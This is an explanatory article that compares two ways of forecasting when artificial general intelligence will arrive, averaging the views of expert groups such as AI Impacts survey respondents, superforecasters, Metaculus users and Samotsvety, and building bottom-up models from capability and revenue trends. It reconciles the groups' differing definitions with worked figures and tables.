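# Forecasting AGI by averaging expert groups or by reasoning from capability trends

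## Two ways to estimate when AGI will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as humans. Some definitions require it to do every task a human can do, others require most work that earns money, and a few add robotics. Its arrival date matters to anyone planning more than a few years ahead, including governments writing safety rules, companies building data centres and students choosing a career. Forecasters commonly estimate the date in one of two ways. Some average the opinions of several expert groups. Others use bottom-up forecasting, in which they work out what an AGI would require and project current trends until they reach that level.

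Benjamin Todd brought the two approaches together in a short review for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Todd (2025), in *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, reviewed the forecasts of five groups: leaders of AI companies, published AI researchers, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions) surveyed in 2022, and Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters with a particular interest in AI. He listed strengths and weaknesses for each group and found none of them especially reliable. In the current version, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, he puts "some weight on all the groups" and reaches a qualitative conclusion that experts regard AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility, but many of them expect it much later. He adds that he mostly prefers to think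 about the question "bottom up", and refers readers to another article for that approach.

He doesn't say how much "some weight" is, so nobody can recompute his conclusion. One explicit way to do what he describes is to give each of the five groups a fifth of the weight, but this gives individual forecasters very different amounts of influence. Metaculus has nearly 2,000 responses to its AGI question, while Samotsvety's forecast came from eight people, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed AGI forecasts in 2022 and 2023. One Samotsvety member would therefore move the result about 250 times as much as one Metaculus user. Whether that ratio is right is a matter of judgment.

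### Reading a timeline

In AGI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. Forecasters usually state it cumulatively, giving for each year the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of it. This chance can only rise or stay level over time, and it need not reach 100%, because AGI might never arrive. Here is a made-up example.

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
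|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2031 | 25% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2045 | 70% |
| 2060 | 85% |
| 2100 | 92% |

The median year is 2036, where the right-hand column reaches 50%. The 25% year is 2031. Both are quantiles, or years by which the probability reaches a stated level. If the level falls between two rows, the year has to be interpolated. For example, a straight line from 70% in 2045 to 85% in 2060 gives 2050 as the 75% year. A curved line would give a slightly different answer.

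The median of 2036 means that this imaginary forecaster puts half of the probability on AGI arriving by the end of that year and half on it arriving later or never. It is not a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2036, which gets about 5% because the forecaster spreads 25 percentage points over the five years from 2032 to 2036. A mean year would be a worse summary, because it would depend almost entirely on what one assumes about the 8% assigned to "after 2100 or never".

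Real timelines tend to have the same lopsided shape. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecast when an automated coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can take over all the coding work of an AGI developer. His median was 2032.5, five years after his 10% year of 2027.5 and more than fifty years before his 90% year of 2085. Two people can agree on a median and still disagree badly about the next three years, which are often what matters for a decision.

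Some methods of combining forecasts use odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 25% is odds of 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3. A probability of 50% is even odds, and 90% is 9 to 1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. Odds make differences near the ends of the probability scale easier to see. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% raises them by only about 4%.

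### Inside view, outside view and deference

Someone who takes the outside view asks how often similar things happen and ignores most of the details. Someone who takes the inside view reasons from those details, including chips, algorithms, budgets, and what current systems can and can't do.

A very pure outside view of AGI treats each year of AI research as a failed trial. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial, after *n* failures and no successes, at 1/(*n* + 2). Counting from 1956, the usual birth date of the field, through 2025 gives 70 failures, so the rule yields 1/72, or 1.4%, for the next year and about 12% for the next ten. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" report refined this approach, partly because Laplace's rule starts from an implausible 50% for the first year. Epoch AI lists his result as 6% by 2030, with a median beyond 2100. Ajeya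 Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 took an inside view. She estimated how much computation it would take to train something comparable to a brain, then asked when a developer could afford it. Her median in the same list is 2052. The two estimates differ because Davidson and Cotra counted different things as evidence.

These two views don't correspond exactly to the two methods. Averaging expert groups resembles an outside view because whoever does the averaging needs no theory of AI, but the people in the groups do have theories. Epoch AI thought it likely that most of the personal forecasts it had gathered relied on an inside view of recent progress.

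Deference means adopting a probability because others hold it. Suppose a researcher's own analysis gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, and colleagues she respects average 30%. If she now says 45%, she has deferred halfway. That may well be her most accurate estimate, and the one she should act on. But it is a poor input to an average of experts' forecasts, because it already includes her colleagues' opinions, which are counted again when they report their own.

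It therefore helps to know whether a forecaster is reporting a model's output or an overall view. Lifland publishes both. With his settings, the model gave a median of late 2030, while his overall view was mid-2032. He attributed the gap mainly to mistakes he might have made unknowingly and to possible shortages of training data, which the model leaves out. He made this adjustment using his own judgement, with little deference to others. But 80,000 Hours points out that Lifland is also one of the leaders of Samotsvety. Readers can therefore encounter his reasoning both through an expert group and through a bottom-up model, and mistake it for two separate pieces of evidence.

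### Averaging the expert groups

Written out as steps, the procedure that Todd sketches looks like this.

1. Define the event and pick a year, for instance AI that does every task better and more cheaply than humans by the end of 2030.
2. Choose the groups. Todd took five. Nothing dictates that number, and under equal weighting anyone who splits one group into two gives its members more of the total.
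3. Find each group's probability for that event and year. Groups have seldom answered exactly that question, so this step usually involves interpolating between years, and either correcting for different definitions or letting them stand.
4. Decide what to do about old forecasts: use them as they are, adjust them, or drop them.
5. Give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
6. Combine the probabilities. The simplest rule is the linear pool, which multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. A common rival averages the logarithms of the odds.
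7. Repeat for other years until there is a curve, and read the median from it.

Every step except the arithmetic involves judgement. Epoch AI carried out most of these steps in public, with weights from eight staff respondents. It used the linear pool to combine explicit models and the odds rule to combine people's overall judgements. It warned that the result for the models was sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the combining rule. The personal forecasts were closer together, so the choice of rule mattered less for them.

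One reason to average the views of expert groups is that nobody has all the relevant information. Company leaders see systems before release. Academic researchers know the technology and have less of a stake in any one company. Good forecasters know how to turn vague evidence into probabilities. Averaging draws on all three groups, and it also protects the person doing it from her own enthusiasm or scepticism.

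Averaging also has a mathematical justification. Suppose a forecast is scored by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The plain average of a set of forecasts then never scores worse than its members do on average. For example, if two groups forecast 20% and 80%, one will score 0.04 and the other 0.64 whether or not the event happens, for a mean of 0.34. The average of their forecasts, 50%, will score 0.25. A reader who can't tell which group is best should therefore average the forecasts rather than pick one at random. The average can still score worse than the best group, so a reader who can tell which group that is should lean towards it.

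Averaging improves accuracy mostly by cancelling errors that point in different directions, but errors in AGI forecasts seem to have pointed the same way. 80,000 Hours reports that all five groups shortened their estimates in recent years. If the newer estimates are better, the older ones were all too long, and so was any average of them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that decision-makers may get more from understanding the views of technological change behind the forecasts than from averaging the forecasts as if they were independent data points.

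### Building a forecast from the bottom up

The alternative starts from the machine and leaves the opinions aside.

1. Say what an AGI must be able to do, and choose something measurable to stand for it, such as training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model) or the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.
2. Set the level of that quantity at which AGI would exist.
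3. Measure where the quantity stands now and how fast it has been growing.
4. Project the growth, allowing for what might slow it down (chips, electricity, money) and what might speed it up (AI systems doing AI research).
5. Replace single numbers with ranges, draw values from the ranges many times over, and note the year in which each run crosses the level from step 2. The share of runs that have crossed by a given year is the probability for that year.
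6. Adjust for whatever the calculation leaves out.

The AI Futures Project describes a simplified version that uses revenue and omits the ranges. In December 2025 it estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. If the threshold is $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, revenue has to grow 5,000-fold. That would take log 5,000 divided by log 4.1, or about six years, which gives a date of the end of 2031.

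Every part of this estimate is open to dispute. Earlier fast-growing technology sectors all eventually levelled off, as the forecasters note, and nobody knows what revenue would amount to AGI. The October 2026 revision of 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* uses $10 trillion instead and calls that an order-of-magnitude guess. If revenue triples each year, the choice between the two thresholds changes the forecast by about two years.

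That exposure is the main argument for the method. A reader who rejects the threshold can substitute another and see what changes, and can add new data in the same way. The October 2026 article puts frontier revenue at around $100 billion. If that figure covers the same companies, the $100 trillion date is only a few months earlier, because the old trend already implied most of the increase. When a forecast goes wrong, the reader can look for the part that failed.

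When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its earlier model, its median forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, mainly because it had changed how it modeled AI speeding up AI research. New evidence about the world accounted for less of the shift. The project deserves credit for finding and replacing a weak part of its model. But the revision is also a reason for caution, because readers of the earlier version had no measurement they could have used to tell whether its date was off by that much.

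Bottom-up forecasts also contain plenty of judgement. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Todd's bottom-up case puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%, and he writes in 80,000 Hours that the probabilities he gives his scenarios can easily move by 25 points depending on the day. Unlike the guesses behind survey answers, though, the guesses in a bottom-up forecast are in its inputs, where others can find them.

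### What would make one method better

Accuracy would settle which method is better, but no one can measure it. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check calibration, that is, whether things given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Forecasts of steps along the way can resolve soon, and trend-based reasoning produces many of them. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By his account in 80,000 Hours, AI systems had saturated it by September 2026. His forecast was years too slow, and he found out in about thirteen months. A forecast of "50% by 2047" will take longer to check. The AI Futures Project guesses that extrapolating trends has a better historical record than intuition alone, though it has a stake in the question.

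Averaging expert forecasts is less transparent than reasoning from capability trends. Anyone can check the arithmetic of an average, but they can't learn from it why the experts answered as they did or what would change their minds.

How quickly a forecast can be updated depends more on its source than on the method. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, and a new benchmark result can be added to a model the same day, but a survey's results stay fixed until someone runs another. An average of several sources is therefore only as current as its oldest one. The current 80,000 Hours text places Metaculus forecasts from February 2026 beside superforecasters' answers from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its summary table still lists 2027 as the year by which Metaculus forecasters give AGI a 25% chance of arriving, while the text gives 2029.

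A rough average of the expert groups is enough for deciding whether to take early AGI seriously at all, and refining it from 30% to 35% would not change that decision. Todd compares the choice to boarding an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, where the experts' disagreement is no reason to board. Other decisions require more than an average because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given course of action would shift that chance. A bottom-up model can at least help with that question, because a forecaster can slow the growth of compute in it and see how far the date moves. It also suggests what to watch. Sarma and colleagues say, for example, that people should rethink their views if AI systems complete multiweek software projects by themselves or carry out more than half of AI research.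 Judging whether either sign is alarming requires an account of how such abilities lead to AGI, which an average of opinions doesn't provide.

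## Collecting forecasts from each expert group

Averaging the expert groups requires knowing what each group forecast, when, and for what event. The available answers date from 2022 to 2026 and mostly concern different events, and some aren't probabilities. There are also more groups to consider than Todd's five, because the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that runs forecasting studies, now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. The panel's latest answers came more than three years after the superforecaster survey Todd used.

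### AI company leaders

Nobody systematically polls the heads of AI companies. Their forecasts come from interviews, essays and conference talks, so there is no fixed question, no response rate and no record of the leaders who preferred to keep quiet. 80,000 Hours summarizes their statements as AGI in two to five years. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, count leaders of frontier companies (those building the most advanced models) among the credible forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years. Both estimates are loosely worded, but if the first runs from January 2025, the date 80,000 Hours attaches to this group, both cover 2027 to 2030. On that reading, the leaders' predicted dates did not change over the year.

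Converting the leaders' range of years into probabilities requires guessing what they meant. 80,000 Hours interprets their forecast as a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, but warns that the leaders' definition of AGI is unclear. Someone else might treat "two to five years" as an 80% range, with a 10% chance that AGI comes before January 2027 and a 10% chance that it comes after January 2030. On a straight line between those points, the chance of AGI reaches 25% in mid-2027.

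Some statements are even harder to turn into forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or the government will be overthrown. The magazine treats an overthrow that soon as an outlier view even among people who fear such risks. His remark suggests that very powerful AI could be months away, but he doesn't specify a capability. And because "a reasonable chance" might mean 5% or 40%, anyone including his remark in an average would have to make up a number.

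Company leaders are still worth listening to for their inside knowledge. Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In a report of 5 November 2026, they concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own research. An Anthropic executive who forecasts AGI can therefore draw on evidence that readers of the forecast can't check.

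The same executives raise money and recruit staff partly on the promise that AGI is close. They are also self-selected for short timelines, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to found a company to build it. 80,000 Hours points to both problems but doesn't dismiss the group, because its members have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Todd (2026) finds in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they were only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

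### Published AI researchers

Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest survey.

Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that her team picks leading publication venues and writes to every author whose address it can find. The team used two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, until 2022, and has used six venues since. It keeps the invitation vague so that people who worry about AI have no special reason to accept. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". The team also pays respondents and sends many reminders. In 2023, about 15% of the people it contacted took part.

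The main target is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that science continues without major disruption. Some name the years by which the chance of HLMI reaches three set levels, while others give the chance for three set dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how an analyst then fits a continuous probability distribution to each person's three points and combines the distributions into one curve. The "50% year" is where the combined curve crosses 50%, so it depends partly on the analyst's choice of distribution and method of combining. Sarma and colleagues note that question framing can also shift estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

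*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that the 2016 survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. In the 2022 survey, the 50% year was 2060. The October 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 result, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). The move from two venues to six could account for some of the drop, as could the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. A change of questions can't explain it, because almost all of them were identical to those in the earlier surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

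AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The 50% year for HLMI had moved earlier again, to 2042. It was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the 2024 survey. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. (The article gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey.) The forecast for full automation of labour, where machines can carry out every occupation, was far later, at 2098.

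Because 85% to 90% of the invited researchers didn't take part, the ones who did may be unusual. Grace reports that in 2023, people with a first degree from Asia replied at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a fully representative sample might give a somewhat earlier date. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the total. AI safety researchers were probably keener than most to respond. However, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction or something similar as everyone else. That comparison is reassuring about the risk answers, but AI Impacts doesn't report the same check for the dates.

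The shortage of company researchers in the survey is probably a bigger problem. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks staff at frontier companies are under-represented, because those companies are publishing less at the venues the team draws on. If these researchers expect AGI sooner, as their employers do, the survey's forecast date for AGI is too late. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published.

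Publishing AI papers also doesn't make someone a good forecaster. 80,000 Hours points out that a specialist in one kind of algorithm may know little about trends across the field. As a group, the 2023 respondents gave some inconsistent answers. They put a 25% chance on machines doing every task better than humans by around 2032, yet the median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Individuals may not have contradicted themselves, because different respondents saw different questions.

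A small poll suggests that opinion has moved since 2024. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results: 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. Together, about two thirds thought AGI already existed or would within five years. The definition was looser than HLMI, requiring only that a system handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. More than half also thought that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is a reason to doubt that a survey from December 2024 still describes what researchers think, but it is small and was run by a news publication, so it can't replace the AI Impacts series.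 The share of people who choose a date also isn't a probability.

### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains the source of the superforecaster figure in Todd's review. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters from the Good Judgment Project's forecasting tournaments. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) sets out the AI results. Participants forecast first alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win prizes for good ones. Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring on long-run questions, which rewards participants for predicting what other forecasters will say.

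The main question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four conditions:

- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judges try hard to expose the machine.
- It answers questions well across diverse fields of expertise.
- It does well on programming problems of the kind set in job interviews.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

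Between 32 and 34 superforecasters answered, and their median forecast for AGI was 2060. They gave a 5% chance of it arriving before 2035 and a 5% chance of it arriving after 2120. The experts' median was 2046, but only 23 or 24 of them answered, and the group included specialists in nuclear and biological risk. Only nine worked on AI, and their median was also 2046.

80,000 Hours gives the superforecasters' 25% year as 2048 in its text and 2047 in its table. The participants supplied only their 5%, 50% and 95% years, so any 25% year has to be interpolated. A straight line from 5% in 2035 to 50% in 2060 gives 2046. Hadshar shows that the tournament's question shared only some of the conditions of the main Metaculus question and was easier to satisfy, although 80,000 Hours describes the target as the same one that Metaculus uses.

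Other questions in the same project produced much longer timelines. Superforecasters gave only a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, the median of 78 superforecaster answers was a 13% chance that, by 2070, there would be AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or that would change the world as profoundly. Hadshar also reports outright inconsistencies. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Their median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year was 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, although the chance by the later date cannot be lower. Estimates of what superforecasters thought in 2022 can therefore vary widely depending on the question chosen.

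As the superforecasters discussed the advanced AI question during the tournament, the spread of their median estimates fell by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts rose by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged because they learned from one another's arguments, or because they learned to predict one another's forecasts, which reciprocal scoring rewards. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

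### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In its more recent project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asks panel members new questions in repeated waves. The experts include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI. Its definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

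That assumption is easy to leave out when copying the numbers, and omitting it makes the experts look more confident of AGI by 2050 than they are. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would put the assumption at 80% and the chance of AGI by 2050, if it holds, at 50%, which makes her overall chance 40%. Her overall chance would reach 50% only when her conditional probability rose to 62.5%, some time after 2050.

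There is no agreed test for AGI, so the institute will settle the question by the panel's future opinion. This approach has already led to one misreading. On another question, about the pace of AI progress up to 2030, the experts predicted on average that 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. The institute at first presented this figure as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate could also answer 23% if she expects that share of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. The 80% answer to the AGI question is a probability, but it is the probability that a majority of the panel will judge that AGI has arrived. That judgment might come years after the event if panelists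 argue over whether a system qualifies.

Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do, at least on these questions. In 2022 their median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts', but in 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. They also gave an earlier date for a nearer milestone, AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster expected it in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. The two projects had different experts and definitions, so the size of the change means little, but the 2060 figure is out of date as a measure of superforecasters' views.

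The experts disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, they found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about. The panel therefore offers a check on the companies' claims from people with less to gain, though most of its members don't see unreleased models.

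### Metaculus

Metaculus is open to anyone with an account. Three of the four conditions in its main AGI question resemble those in the XPT: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many academic fields, and interview-level programming problems. In place of the Atari game, Metaculus requires robotic skill, tested by assembling a complicated model car from instructions.

80,000 Hours reports that, as of February 2026, users gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020 the median forecast was about 50 years away, or roughly 2070. By 31 October 2022 it had fallen to 2040, according to Hadshar. The median and the 25% year each moved two years later in the twelve months after early 2025, so the median must have been about 2031 at the start of that period. Shifts of decades within five years show that users respond to news, but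 it's harder to say whether they were responding too slowly before or too strongly afterwards.

80,000 Hours argues that the definition is too strict in one way and too loose in another. Robotics lags behind other abilities, so an AI might do most remote jobs and still fail the car test. An AI might also meet all four conditions but be unable to do most remote jobs, because the conditions don't involve long projects or new scientific ideas. The forecast could therefore be too late or too early as an estimate of when AGI in the ordinary sense will arrive.

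The forecasters choose to take part, and they seem to be unusually interested in AI. They can also generally see the current community forecast when they enter their own. Their nearly 2,000 responses therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

### Samotsvety

Samotsvety's forecasts are also old now. Its founders, including Lifland, had done very well as a team in an online forecasting competition, and they invited others with strong records. A few members joined through social connections, which tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI.

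In 2022, eleven members gave their chances of AGI. Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers to each question and averaged the rest using odds. He got 32% for the next 20 years and 73% by 2100. Individual answers for the next 20 years ranged from 10% to 70%. To check whether the group's leanings affected the result, he also averaged the answers of the five members who hadn't been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined, and got 26% for the next 20 years. Any effect of that involvement was small compared with the disagreement within the group.

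This forecast is unusually easy to compare with the XPT follow-up survey a few months later, because the two defined AGI in nearly the same way. Samotsvety gave a 32% chance by about 2042, while the XPT superforecasters gave 13% by 2070, almost three decades later. Neither the definition nor the date of the forecasts can explain much of that difference. Samotsvety's members had spent weeks discussing a long report on AI risk, and several had some AI expertise, but they had also joined a group that took a particular interest in the subject. We can't tell from these forecasts how much of the difference came from what they knew and how much from who chose to join.

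In January 2023 Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, according to Hadshar. 80,000 Hours puts the 2030 figure at about 28% and infers a 25% chance by 2029. Interpolating linearly between Hadshar's 2030 and 2050 figures gives a 50% chance by about 2042. The 31% chance by 2030 is roughly the probability that the 2022 forecast gave for a date twelve years later. But the 2023 forecast used a different target, a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who could consult experts. Such a system might exist well before AI could replace human labour, so the group's views may have shifted by less than twelve years.

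### The forecasts side by side

Some forecasts are older than others, but this explains only part of the spread between the groups. The Metaculus and LEAP forecasts both date from the first half of 2026, yet their 50% years are at least 14 years apart. An empty cell in the table means no figure was published for that group and date.

| Group | Date asked | Target | 25% year | 50% year | Main weakness |
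|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | AGI, not clearly defined | 2026 | | Financial interest in short timelines |
| Published AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | About 2032 | 2047 | Little forecasting expertise |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | | 2042 | Too few frontier-company staff |
| XPT superforecasters | To October 2022 | Advanced AI, four conditions | 2047 or 2048 | 2060 | Forecasts predate ChatGPT |
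| XPT experts | To October 2022 | Advanced AI, four conditions | | 2046 | At most 24 answers, many from outside AI |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | | 2050, if before 2100 | Panel's opinion may lag behind events |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | | 2047, if before 2100 | Panel's opinion may lag behind events |
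| Metaculus users | February 2026 | Four conditions, including robotics | 2029 | 2033 | Self-selected for interest in AI |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | Adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human | About 2029 | | Very small group with a prior interest in AI |

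## Making forecasts of different things comparable

Most of the dates in the table above are for different events, so their average would have no clear meaning. Suppose two forecasters both expect machines to master desk work in 2035 and all work in 2055. If a pollster asks one about desk work and the other about all work, the average of their answers is 2045, a year in which neither forecaster expects either event. The pollster would also report a 20-year disagreement, even though the forecasters agree about both events.

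Anyone averaging the groups' forecasts therefore has to choose one event and convert each group's answer into a probability of that event by a given date. Some of this work is arithmetic, but the largest correction mostly is not, since it adjusts for differences in the events the groups forecast.

### Every task or every occupation

Median forecasts within a single survey differed by 69 years depending on the target. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers all tasks, and 774 about full automation of labour, which covers all occupations. For both targets, it told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes from simply being human, as with jurors, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation.

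That order looks backwards because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet all four surveys show the gap, according to figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and, for 2024, Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
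| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Todd suggests in 80,000 Hours that respondents may picture people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after machines have become better at every task. Respondents who reasoned that way ignored their instructions, but the mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues make a similar one when they write that full automation, as the survey defines it, requires economic deployment as well as capability. If Todd is right, the 2116 forecast is partly about deployment and shouldn't be included in an average of capability forecasts.

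*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several other possible explanations without choosing between them, including that respondents thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. If so, the HLMI answers would be close to a forecast of cognitive AGI, which would again make them the better input. One result counts somewhat against both this explanation and Todd's. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. They most often named computer and mathematical jobs, followed by scientific ones. Neither manual trades nor the clergy were in the top five categories.

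Those earlier questions may have caused part of the gap. The same respondents had just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. If thinking through particular jobs made them more cautious, their answers may be better considered, and 2047 may be too early.

Only the people answering about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption alone probably can't explain the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. Adamczewski calculates that the full automation forecast had reached only 20% by 2051, when the HLMI forecast was above 50%. For disruption to explain the gap, respondents would have had to see at least a 60% chance of one bad enough to stop automation by then.

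Todd also suggests that people answered carelessly. If so, neither date deserves much trust, and the gap between them roughly indicates the size of the errors.

Adamczewski treats the two targets as two wordings of one question and combines them. He uses the median respondent rather than the mean and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. HLMI is a reasonable default for an average about capability because its wording fits best. But nobody knows what caused the gap, so repeating the calculation with the full automation figures is worthwhile. If researchers are one of five equally weighted groups, replacing their 50% with 20% lowers the average by six percentage points.

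### Definitions that overlap

Surveys also define "HLMI" differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their respondents' median year for a 50% chance of this was 2040. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Both targets are easier to meet than AI Impacts' "every task". Sarma and colleagues at one point attach Müller and Bostrom's definition to the AI Impacts result, which makes the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts seem more sceptical than they were.

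Logic sometimes shows which way to correct a forecast. Machines that could do every task better than people could almost certainly meet Metaculus's four conditions, so a consistent forecaster must consider meeting those conditions by any given date at least as likely as the arrival of such machines. Metaculus users' median of 2033 and AI researchers' median of 2042 could therefore come from people with the same views. Sarma and colleagues expect this pattern in general, because forecasting platforms need verifiable criteria, and narrower targets are easier to reach.

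Metaculus's conditions include robotics but no long projects, so we can't deduce whether they will be met before or after an AI can do most remote jobs. Anyone who uses the Metaculus forecast for remote-work AGI has to guess whether to move it earlier or later.

In another case the definitions make the disagreement more puzzling. LEAP requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional only in mainly non-physical occupations, which seems easier to achieve than HLMI. Yet even assuming AGI arrives this century, the LEAP experts' median was 2050, eight years later than the researchers'. The groups may really disagree, or the LEAP experts may expect their colleagues to take years to recognise AGI.

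### Capability, deployment and social effect

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often run together:

- Capability: a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment: people use that ability in widely available products or ordinary work.
- Social effect: productivity, employment, national security or international politics begins to change measurably.

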